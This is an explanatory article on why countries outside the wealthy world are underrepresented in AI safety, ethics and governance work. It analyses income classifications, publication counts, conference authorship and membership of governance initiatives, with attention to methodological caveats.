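# Global representation in AI safety and benefit work: why engagement from outside wealthy countries remains limited

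## Which countries and which kinds of participation are meant

Global representation in AI safety and benefit work refers to which countries are home to the people who study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, write the rules for it, and direct projects meant to spread its gains. Most of these people live in a few wealthy countries or in China, while people who use AI live in many more places. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), high-income countries have 17% of the world's population but account for 87% of notable AI models, roughly those that mattered to the field. Yet middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, generated more than 40% of the traffic to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in mid-2025.

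Even this contrast depends on how countries are classified by income. The World Bank counts China as middle-income, so the other 13% of models includes every notable model that Chinese laboratories built, and these probably make up most of that share.

### Labels for countries

Each July the World Bank sorts economies into four classes by gross national income per person in the previous calendar year, converted to US dollars at smoothed exchange rates. For the year to June 2027, economies at $1,175 or less are low income, those up to $4,635 are lower-middle, those up to $14,375 are upper-middle, and the rest are high income, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). "Low- and middle-income country" (LMIC) means any country below the high-income class. The World Bank list for the year to June 2026 has China and Brazil as upper-middle income, India and Kenya as lower-middle,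 and Singapore and the six Gulf monarchies as high. None of these countries was among the six that changed class in July 2026, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

Anyone can check these income classes, which is their great advantage, but revised statistics can move a country from one class to another. Togo left the low-income class mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%. Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought.

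The political labels "Global South", "Global Majority" and "majority world" are looser, overlapping names for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and Oceania. The closest thing to a rule is *Country classification*, from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Its "developing" economies are those of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. These include Singapore and Qatar, which are both richer per person than most of Europe. The Group of 77, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations, also includes Singapore and all six Gulf monarchies, alongside China, India and Kenya, according to the membership list that the Convention on Biological Diversity reproduces.

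Scholars of AI governance disagree about how to classify China. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, finds the term "Global South" useful for building solidarity but grants that it hides large differences between countries, and that China's industrial and standard-setting power blurs the line between North and South. Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, treat China in *The Differentiated Global South* as a separate power alongside the United States and the European Union. They define the South as the countries outside the core of AI's supply chain and rule-making, and divide it into four types, one of which includes India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

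The choice of label can change an answer about tenfold. The *AI safety* tables from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, list the ten countries with the most highly cited AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. China has 16% of those articles, Singapore 3% and India 2%. Kenya and the Gulf states are not in the top ten. The last column below adds up the shares under each label. The sums run slightly high because an article with authors in two countries counts for both.

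| Grouping | China | India | Kenya | Singapore | Gulf states | Share of highly cited safety articles, top-ten countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing economies (UNCTAD) or Group of 77 | in | in | in | in | in | 21% |
| Low- and middle-income countries (World Bank) | in | in | in | out | out | 18% |
| Global South in the sense of Cai and Guan | out | in | in | in, with Southeast Asia | in | 5% |
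| Low- and middle-income countries without China | out | in | in | out | out | 2% |

The top row can be used to argue that the South takes part in safety research, and the bottom row to argue that it doesn't. Kenya belongs to every grouping but adds nothing to any of their totals. A figure for LMICs therefore mostly reflects China's participation unless China is reported separately.

### Safety, ethics, governance and benefit

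The kinds of work also need careful definition. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by main focus. It defines "AI safety" as research on making highly capable systems behave as intended, understanding how they work internally, and guarding against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It defines "AI ethics" as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. On those definitions, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. A country whose researchers studied discrimination throughout that period would seem to fall behind in safety even though their work had not changed. Whether safety should exclude such work is also disputed.

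AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Governments, companies and standards bodies do most of this work, so the United Nations' count of 118 countries absent from the leading governance initiatives doesn't show where safety researchers live. AI benefit work means projects that bring AI's gains to people who would otherwise miss out on them, such as in health, farming or education.

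AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own camp. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 6,442 that matched hand-made lists of safety and ethics keywords and then passed a language model's check, and they scored each paper by the share of its matching vocabulary that came from the safety list. They then linked co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

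The separation seems real but looser than the 83.1% suggests. By the same keyword scores, 51% of authors with two or more papers had used both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the camps, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps. With shuffled labels that figure was still 52.9%, so most of the dependence on a few well-connected authors has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

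They recorded no countries, but other counts show how the split can affect a country's apparent standing. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 publications on bias in AI, a core subject of AI ethics. China's share of authorship was 1.5% in general fairness, which supplies definitions and benchmarks to the rest of the field, but 19.1% in bias research on language models. In the Emerging Technology Observatory data, 12% of all AI safety articles have a Chinese-affiliated author. The two datasets were built too differently for the size of the gap between them to mean anything, but a reader who saw only the general-fairness papers would conclude that China barely takes part.

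### The representation ratio and its baselines

A country's share of some activity means little until one divides it by something:

representation ratio = (country's share of the activity) ÷ (country's share of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means that participation is proportional to the baseline. By the World Bank's figures for notable models, with population as the baseline, the ratio is about 5.1 (87 ÷ 17) for high-income countries and about 0.16 (13 ÷ 83) for all others. The AI company Anthropic publishes a ratio of this kind for its Claude models, dividing each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population. In 2025 it reported values including 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Anthropic ranks India second in the world by share of use, with 5.8%, but 101st of 116 countries after adjusting for population.

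World population is the natural baseline if each person has an equal claim to a say in AI or to its gains. It ignores who has the training to do the work. India has 4% of AI safety articles and nearly 18% of the world's people, so its ratio of article share to population share is about 0.2.

Someone who cares mainly about competence will prefer to compare countries by safety articles per AI researcher, on the grounds that safety research needs people who already know the field. ThePrint (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India and 220,520 in the United States. India's 2,327 safety articles are about a fifth of the American 11,829. That makes India's output about 5% of the American level per inhabitant, but about 86% per AI researcher. The calculation is rough because it compares articles from 2019 to 2024 with a headcount for 2025,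 and for highly cited articles the figure per researcher drops to about 27%. Even so, most of India's shortfall in volume seems to come from having few AI researchers for its population, rather than from those researchers choosing other topics. This explanation fits China less well. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found Chinese-affiliated authors less prevalent in safety than in AI research overall, in comparison with American ones, though it counted only articles with an English title or abstract.

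This baseline takes the present distribution of researchers as given, so a ratio of 1 would not reveal whether weak universities or emigration had kept people out of AI research at home. An Indian researcher who takes a job in California counts toward the American total, and charts from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* show that India lost many more AI authors and inventors than it gained for much of the period since 2010.

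The third possible baseline is the people affected by AI. Medical researchers have used an equivalent for some time. *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes* divides a group's percentage of trial participants by its percentage of the people who have the disease. In *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, a ratio below 0.8 counts as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation. This approach treats participation as fair when it matches the burden a group carries. But that burden is hard to measure, and *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* cautions that figures for who has a disease depend partly on who gets to see a doctor. The problem is arguably worse for AI. If "affected" means "uses AI", Nigeria's low use of Claude weakens its claim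 to participate, even though low use may be the very disadvantage at issue. If the harm in question is a catastrophe that would reach everyone, the baseline is world population again.

### Presence and influence

Even a perfect ratio would not show whether the people counted had any influence, meaning whether they changed the agenda or the decision rather than only being present in the room or on the author list. Png argues that AI governance can increase presence without increasing influence, and calls this the "paradox of participation", a term borrowed from earlier writers. Forums invite delegates from the South, perhaps even in proportion to population, but the same people keep control over money, agendas and decisions, and the structural harms continue. As evidence, Png points to subjects that Southern scholars and activists raise and the main forums neglect, including the ownership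 of digital infrastructure, the labour and minerals behind AI, and the testing of unfinished products on people in poorer countries.

This argument rests on theory and cases and does not measure influence. In its broadest form it is hard to refute, because any harm that persists after inclusion counts in its favour. A narrower version can be tested by checking whether an agenda or a decision changed after new participants arrived. Png gives some evidence that such change can happen, citing historians who trace international norms to poorer countries that blocked proposals and drafted their own after the Second World War.

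Cai and Guan agree that being a signatory means little by itself, but their remedy is for countries to build their own capacity. They judge a country's inclusion by whether it can evaluate AI models, regulate what its public bodies buy, build datasets and get computing power.

First authorship is a rough measure of influence in research, because the first author has usually led the work. Among the papers that Shrestha and colleagues analysed, authors in India appear on 25 and lead 20 of them, while authors in the United Kingdom appear on 79 and lead 47. Researchers in India therefore contribute to few of these papers on bias, but lead most of those they contribute to. Benefit work may be different. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), a study of 38 projects, raises the possibility that a Southern partner provides data and access to communities while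 the Northern partner keeps control of publication and credit. The study does not establish this, because most of the people interviewed came from the North.

### Four candidate explanations

Researchers and governments have offered many reasons for the imbalance, most of which reduce to four. All four can be true at once, and a single fact can fit more than one, but each leads to different predictions. For example, *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) names both the expense and the visa rules involved in attending conferences in person as barriers for scholars from the Global South. Such a conference therefore fits both the explanation based on resources and the one based on who gets let in.

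- Lack of resources. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes researchers in the Global South who work with limited computing power and little labelled data, and the World Bank puts 77% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres in high-income countries. If this is the main cause, the gap should be about as wide in other AI research that needs the same equipment, and money or computing power should narrow it.
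- Exclusion by gatekeepers, meaning the reviewers, funders, employers and organisers who decide what counts and who comes in. Silva and Oduro argue that frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI models), government safety institutes and research nonprofits now settle which risks get measured. Here one would expect the same work to fare worse under a name or an address from a poorer country, which an experiment can check.
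- Different priorities. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) puts large-scale disruption of labour markets and the manipulation of public opinion among the risks for Africa. A country with other priorities should be scarce in safety as conferences define it and easier to find in neighbouring fields. The same work also reports that only 26.8% of the African states it measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, and blames severe gaps in capacity, so its authors would not accept priorities as the whole story.
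- Location near the companies that build frontier AI. The World Bank credits the United States with 62% of all notable models ever made, and jobs, access to unreleased models and informal contacts may come with living nearby. Wealthy countries without such companies provide the test, because they should be under-represented too, even though they have the money.

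## What publication counts show

Most figures on who does AI safety research come from bibliometric counts, which sort published papers by their authors' countries. Anyone making such a count has to decide which papers belong to the field, how to assign them to countries, and how to divide the credit when a paper's authors work in several countries.

### How a count is made

Choosing which papers to count is the hardest part, because no journal or archive has an agreed category for AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory therefore wrote its own definition, roughly research that helps AI systems work as intended in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each as safety research or not. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in a database of more than 280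 million scholarly works.

The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the database, about 73% of the articles it labels as safety research deserve the label, and it finds about 80% of all the articles that should have it. Human readers were not much more consistent. When other researchers independently labeled 256 of the same articles, the two sets of labels matched 75% of the time.

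The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and the monitoring of AI systems, so it is much wider than the one Silva and Oduro used. It excludes moral argument about what fairness means, studies of the field itself, and most work on public policy. A Nairobi legal scholar's work on how Kenya should regulate AI would probably fall outside it.

The tables assign each author to a country based on the organisation the author lists on the paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the site that publishes the tables, describes full counting, in which an article counts once for every country with at least one author on it.

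Fractional counting instead divides each paper among the countries involved. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the example of a paper with four authors at American institutions, one in China and one in France. The table below adds a second paper, by a single author in India, and assumes that the four US-based authors work at the same university.

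| Counting rule | United States | China | France | India | Total for two papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

Full counting is better for measuring how many papers a country had any part in, and fractional counting is better for estimating how much of the work it did. Full counting overstates the contribution of countries whose researchers often join large foreign teams as junior partners.

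Together, these choices can change an answer by a factor of two. Hung counts fractionally by author and puts China at nearly 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025. iAfrica, reporting on Stanford's AI Index, puts China at 17.8% in 2024. China's share can't have doubled in a year, so most of the gap must come from differences in method.

### AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024

The first four columns of figures below come from the Emerging Technology Observatory. The fifth is the number of articles divided by each country's approximate 2024 population. The last is the percentage of each country's safety articles that are among the most cited 10% for their publication year.

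| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles per million people | In the most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 35 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 5 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 31 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 36 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 1.6 | 4% |
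| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 37 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 44 | 19% |

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so its representation ratio is about 5 (21 ÷ 4.2). China's is about 0.7 and India's about 0.2. Classifier errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if half the American articles were mislabelled and every Indian one was genuine, the United States would still produce about eleven times as many per person as India.

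These figures are evidence that safety research does not depend on living near the companies that build frontier AI. Australia and Canada do at least as well per person as the United States, though neither is home to a leading frontier developer. Singapore's 3% share of highly cited safety articles is about 40 times its share of the world's population. But the Observatory defines safety research broadly, and proximity may matter more for work that needs access to unreleased models.

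Wealth fits the pattern better, with at least one exception. Japan has only about 7.5 articles per million people, closer to China than to Germany. Language may be part of the reason, because the Almanac leaves out any article with neither an English title nor an English abstract, and Japanese is the database's most common title language after English.

India published almost 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, an increase of 1,481%. If output grew at a steady rate in both countries, India went from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, while the United States went from about 1,500 to about 2,500. India would then have published about 40% as many articles as the United States in 2024, compared with 20% over the full six years. Per person, the United States would still have published about ten times as many in 2024.

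The rapid growth also makes India's citation average misleadingly low, because a larger share of its work is recent and has had little time to attract citations. The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing articles only with others from the same year, and India still does badly. About 4% of its safety articles are in the most cited tenth, compared with 14% of American and Chinese ones. Citation counts alone aren't enough to tell whether the work is weaker, whether it appears in less visible places, or whether readers pass over it because of where it comes from.

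The national shares in the table are also probably somewhat too low, because the Observatory's worldwide total includes articles without a usable affiliation, which it can't credit to any country. Dividing the American count by the American percentage gives a total of roughly 56,000 safety articles. The ten leading countries have 31,796 between them, even with joint papers counted more than once, so over two-fifths of the articles have no author whom the Observatory places in any of the ten. Some of these articles come from other countries, and others lack a usable affiliation. The tables don't show whether poorer countries lose more articles to missing affiliations than rich ones do.

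### Why the American share differs between releases

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* attributed 40% of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 to the United States. The US share was 30% of about 45,000 articles in the Observatory's follow-up for 2018 to 2023, and it is 21% in the current figures for 2019 to 2024. China's share was 12% in all three periods.

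The records behind the last two American figures must have changed, so the difference between them does not show a nine-point fall in a year. The earlier figure, 30 per cent of 45,000, is about 13,500 articles, and the newer count is 11,829. The count should have risen, because the newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, when American output was much larger.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes several revisions to the database. The Observatory rebuilt the system that matches authors to organisations and countries. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected existing ones, and the Observatory warned that some publication counts would fall as a result. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index, which removed about 7% of its publications. The Observatory found this loss to be fairly even across regions and fields,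 so it can't explain much of the change in share. The loss is also too small to explain the drop in the American count, since taking 7% from 13,500 leaves about 12,600. The new affiliation matching is the likelier cause. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 tables use the revised data.

The American share probably did fall over these years, but the evidence comes from within the latest release. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest rate among the ten leading countries, so the American share of their combined output must have shrunk.

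### Where researchers write about bias and fairness

Publication counts give little support to the idea that a preference for studying bias and fairness explains why few researchers in poorer countries work on AI safety.

Of the 692 papers on AI bias that Shrestha and colleagues analysed, 337 (48.7%) have a first author in the United States, a representation ratio of about 12. India has 20 first-authored papers (2.9%), a ratio of about 0.16, which is slightly lower than its ratio for safety articles. China, the United Kingdom and Germany have another 137, so these three countries and the United States account for more than two-thirds of the total. The US share of first-authored papers is highest in general fairness research, at 58.3%, and lowest in health, at 45.2%. Joint papers are also mostly between rich countries, including 29 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 17 between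 the United States and Canada.

The way Shrestha and colleagues collected papers may exaggerate the American share. They searched five databases and the proceedings of one leading conference with English keywords, then found related papers with citation-mapping tools, which tend to turn up work that is already well connected by citations. They acknowledge that they can't separate a real gap in research output from gaps in database coverage, but they think wider coverage probably wouldn't reverse the pattern.

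They also report a Gini coefficient of 0.784 for first-authored papers, on a scale from 0, when every country has the same number of papers, to 1, when a single country has all of them. The figure covers only the 52 countries with papers in the corpus, and leaving out the rest makes the field look less concentrated than it is.

The correction is simple. Line up the countries from fewest papers to most and plot the running total as a share of all papers. The area under this curve equals (1 − G) ÷ 2, where G is the Gini coefficient. Adding m countries with no papers to the n that have some puts a flat stretch at zero in front of the curve and squeezes the rest into a fraction n ÷ (n + m) of the width. The area shrinks by the same fraction, which gives

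corrected Gini = (nG + m) ÷ (n + m)

For the 193 UN member states, n is 52 and m is 141, so the coefficient rises from 0.784 to about 0.94.

Even the corrected Gini coefficient gives every country the same weight, regardless of population. Perfect equality would mean about 3.6 papers each for India, Tuvalu and every other country, so India's 20 papers are more than five times its equal share. Because national populations vary so much, the coefficient would be high even if every person were equally likely to write a paper. It is a reasonable measure of how few countries the papers come from, but the representation ratio is better for judging who is missing.

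Lenders and Oloo (2024) report a more hopeful trend in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They screened 6,027 search results, kept 1,570 papers from computer science and law, and classified each by the country of its first author. The Global South's share was about 5% in earlier years and appears to have reached almost 20% in 2023. They use UNCTAD's definition of the South, which includes China and Singapore, and the definition as they print it doesn't list South Korea among the Asian countries that count as North. Growth in East Asia could therefore explain much of the rise. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also found that software fairness research is concentrated in the Global North, with some exceptions.

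*NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) breaks down researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, by continent and topic. On average, researchers at institutions in Asia make up 10% of those working on bias, fairness and ethics, but 26.5% of those working on other topics. South America has 0% on all fifteen topics, and Africa has 2% on two of them and 0% on the rest. The percentages for individual topics are all even numbers, which suggests samples of 50 people, so 2% is probably one researcher. Chance could explain a zero on one topic in a sample that small, but it is less likely to explain South America's zeros on all fifteen. Those zeros may still depend on how the researchers were chosen.

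These counts may reflect different priorities. Researchers in poorer countries may be working on farming, health or local languages instead, which none of these corpora would include. But they are no better represented in fairness research than in safety research.

### Papers at the main machine learning conferences

Papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three most prestigious general machine learning conferences, cover the whole field, so they help to show whether the gap is peculiar to safety. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, collected the authors' affiliations from all three, going back to 2006 for NeurIPS. They divided each paper equally among its institutions and assigned each institution to its country's World Bank income group for the year of the paper. The percentages below come from the paper counts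 in their appendix and, as in their method, leave out affiliations that couldn't be matched to a country. The last column gives the share of all papers with those unmatched affiliations.

| Conference | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2006 | 96.6% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 1% |
| NeurIPS 2015 | 96.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0% | under 1% |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 90.0% | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0% | 5% |
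| NeurIPS 2025 | 69.5% | 29.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 20% |
| ICML 2025 | 73.3% | 25.4% | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| ICLR 2026 | 68.3% | 30.7% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 12% |

High-income countries' share of NeurIPS papers fell from 96% to about 70% in a decade, according to data from Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, although they write that the distribution has become more skewed in recent years. The unmatched papers can't account for this drop, because even if all of them came from high-income countries, the 2025 share would be only about 76%.

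The evidence for a persistent gap is much stronger for low- and lower-middle-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries had 0.9% of NeurIPS papers in 2015 and 1.0% in 2025. Their output grew more than elevenfold, from 3.6 papers to 41.4, but the total for all papers matched to a country grew almost as fast, from about 401 to 4,243. Low-income countries contributed the equivalent of two and a half papers in 2025. Together, the two groups have roughly 45% of the world's people and a representation ratio of about 0.02.

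Changes in how countries are classified by income make long-term comparisons harder. Between 2009 and 2010, the total for lower-middle-income countries at NeurIPS fell from 10.8 papers to 3.8, while the upper-middle-income total rose from 0.4 to 9.4, almost certainly because the World Bank moved China up a class. The 2.4% for lower-middle-income countries in 2006 therefore includes China, and the later figures don't.

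China now accounts for most of the upper-middle-income papers. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) examined all the accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor. It also reports that the rest of the world is catching up quickly, but the places it names are all high-income: Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan. The institutions that stand out beyond China and the United States in *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) are also in high-income places, with one university in Abu Dhabi, two in Singapore and one in South Korea.

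Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author entries for China, 9,058 for the United States, 1,120 for South Korea and 1,044 for the United Kingdom. India is not in the top eight, so it has at most 455 entries, the number listed for Australia in eighth place.

China accounts for 46% of the entries from those eight countries, yet all upper-middle-income countries account for only 29% of papers in the count by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues. Counting author entries gives more weight to papers with many authors, and some of the unmatched affiliations may be Chinese. Paper Copilot also seems to include Hong Kong under China, while the World Bank classes it as a separate high-income economy.

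The conference figures suggest that most of the shortfall in lower-middle-income countries extends across machine learning and is not specific to safety. India alone has 4% of safety articles in the Observatory's broad count and 2% of the highly cited ones, while all lower-middle-income countries, including India, have about 1% of papers at the top general conferences. The counting rules and the selectivity of the venues differ too much for a precise comparison. But if people in these countries were avoiding safety in particular, or being kept out of it, we would expect their share of papers to be higher in machine learning as a whole, and it isn't. A lack of resources would explain this pattern, but so would gatekeeping across the entire field.

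### Africa and Latin America

Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.83% of the world's AI publications between 2013 and 2024 (Techweez, 2026, citing Stanford's AI Index). The region has about 15% of the world's people, so its representation ratio, the share of publications divided by the share of population, is about 0.06. The Middle East and North Africa produced 4.27%, but that region includes the rich Gulf states.

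*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) puts the continent's share of AI papers below 5%, with most coming from Tunisia, Egypt, Algeria, Morocco, South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya. A single figure for Africa can therefore hide the difference between a few countries with established universities and dozens with almost no AI research. The paper also points to a shortage of academic staff and to low enrolment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which fewer than a quarter of African students in higher education study.

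The gap extends to scientists who merely use AI. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) compared countries by AI-based papers per inhabitant across the sciences, assigning each paper to its first author's country. Rich countries led both within and outside the physical sciences and engineering, but high rates had spread to almost every region except sub-Saharan Africa.

The evidence for Latin America is thinner. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence*, an older analysis, places Brazil in a middle group with India and Iran, each with between 10,000 and 140,000 AI papers, while the rest of South America has very few. For AI safety, the Observatory's tables give only an upper limit for Brazil. No Latin American country is in the top ten, and tenth-placed Japan has 931 articles, so Brazil must have fewer. Brazil therefore has at most 1.7% of the articles but about 2.6% of the world's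 people, a ratio below about 0.65 and possibly far lower.

### Work that the counts miss

The English-only rule probably affects China most. The Observatory has lost access to many Chinese-language sources and advises particular caution with its figures for China. The rule also excludes papers in Spanish, Portuguese, French or Arabic unless they have an English title or abstract. Lenders and Oloo excluded all papers not in English, and suggest that databases may not systematically include publications from the South. Language is a much weaker explanation for low numbers from India, Nigeria and Kenya, where universities teach largely in English, though databases may still not index regional journals.

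Researchers' affiliations are a poor guide to where they come from or which places they study. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) surveys research on language technology for Africa and lists the institutions behind the papers. The University of Pretoria has the most, with 53 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38. Half of the ten most frequent institutions are outside Africa. A count by affiliation would include a Nigerian doctoral student at Saarland in Germany's total and an American professor who studies Swahili in that of the United States. Masakhane, a community of African researchers that appears on 31 of the papers, has members in many countries, so it might be hard to assign to any one of them.

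Counting publications by affiliation is a defensible way to show which countries have institutions that can support this work, but not whether people from poorer countries take part.

Companies also do safety research that never reaches a journal or archive. The Observatory's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Both American developers release much of their safety work on their own websites and keep some of it private. Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and developers disclose least about the most capable ones. The missing company research is therefore probably concentrated in the United States and China, and probably includes much of the work closest to frontier systems. A complete count would probably lower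 the shares of countries, such as India, that have many university researchers but no frontier developer.

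## Who belongs to and attends AI governance bodies

Governments write most of the rules for AI, and their participation is easier to count than researchers' because most agreements list their signatories. For *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, checked which of the 193 UN member states were party to each of seven international AI initiatives. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 states were party to none.

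| UN regional group | Member states | Party to at least one initiative | Party to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 8 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 48 |

African countries make up 28% of UN members but only 8% of the 75 states that were party to anything.

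### How the sample shaped the count

The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024).

The seven states party to all seven initiatives are the G7 members, because no other country could have joined the G7 statement. Two more states were party to the other six initiatives, so leaving out the G7 statement would raise the number of states party to every initiative to nine. The figure of 118 would stay the same, since every G7 state is also party to the other six.

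Several of the other initiatives were also closed or partly closed to non-members. Only G20 members could adopt the G20 principles, and the Council of Europe's drafting group consisted of its 46 member states and some invited observers. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, therefore counts as involved, while Ethiopia, with about 130 million, does not. The Advisory Body left out single-region initiatives, such as the African Union's.

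It also left out two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that 193 states adopted at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Including them would have reduced the 118 to roughly zero. These texts are not binding, but neither is most of the sample.

Counting states also leaves out population. The G20's 19 member countries have nearly 60% of the world's people, so the 118 absent states have at most about 40%, although they make up 61% of the UN's membership. The count is good evidence that most small and poor countries were outside the main groups in mid-2024, but weaker evidence that most of the world's people were.

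### The early-mover objection

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objected to the count after a draft leaked. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024), he argues that it made sense for the G7 to lead because AI had advanced furthest in those countries, so they had the most pressing need to act and the resources to do it. He adds that a small group of like-minded states can agree on more, and sooner, than 193 states with very different interests.

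Kerry adds that the count leaves out other ways of taking part, and names 19 Global South countries that belong to the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Bletchley group or the "friends" of the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. But the Advisory Body's sample already covered the first three, so only membership in the Hiroshima friends could remove a country from the 118.

The argument about speed is plausible, and the G7 produced a code of conduct within a year. The claim about where AI is most advanced fits the G7 less well. China and India are not members, yet China contributes more papers to NeurIPS than any other country, and India has published more AI safety articles than Canada, which is a member.

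In its final report, published a month after Kerry's article, the Advisory Body accepts part of the objection. It considers selectivity understandable while governments are still experimenting, but argues that wider representation matters more as the rules mature. One reason is fairness, since the technology affects people whose governments had no say. The other is that narrow membership can make the rules ineffective. A ban on a dangerous use of AI, for example, works only if countries everywhere accept it and someone can monitor compliance. Kerry explains well why the G7 went first, but that does not settle who should take part once other countries are affected by the rules.

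Letting other countries join later is only a partial remedy. The G7 drafted the Hiroshima code, and a group of 53 nations then endorsed it. Most of the 53 joined as supporters and had no part in writing the code.

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The table below compares the bodies and agreements that came from the first two summits. Income classes follow the World Bank's list for the year to June 2026, and the country totals exclude the European Union.

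| Body or agreement | Countries | Low- and middle-income | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 10 | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul statement by ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 30 | 11 | 3 |

The African countries are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each time, except in the network, where Kenya is the only one. China signed at Bletchley but did not sign either text at Seoul.

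Some countries that took part in the Seoul summit were not part of its leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries signed the broader statement, but the declaration came from only ten high-income countries and the European Union. The safety institute network grew out of the declaration's annex on cooperation in safety science.

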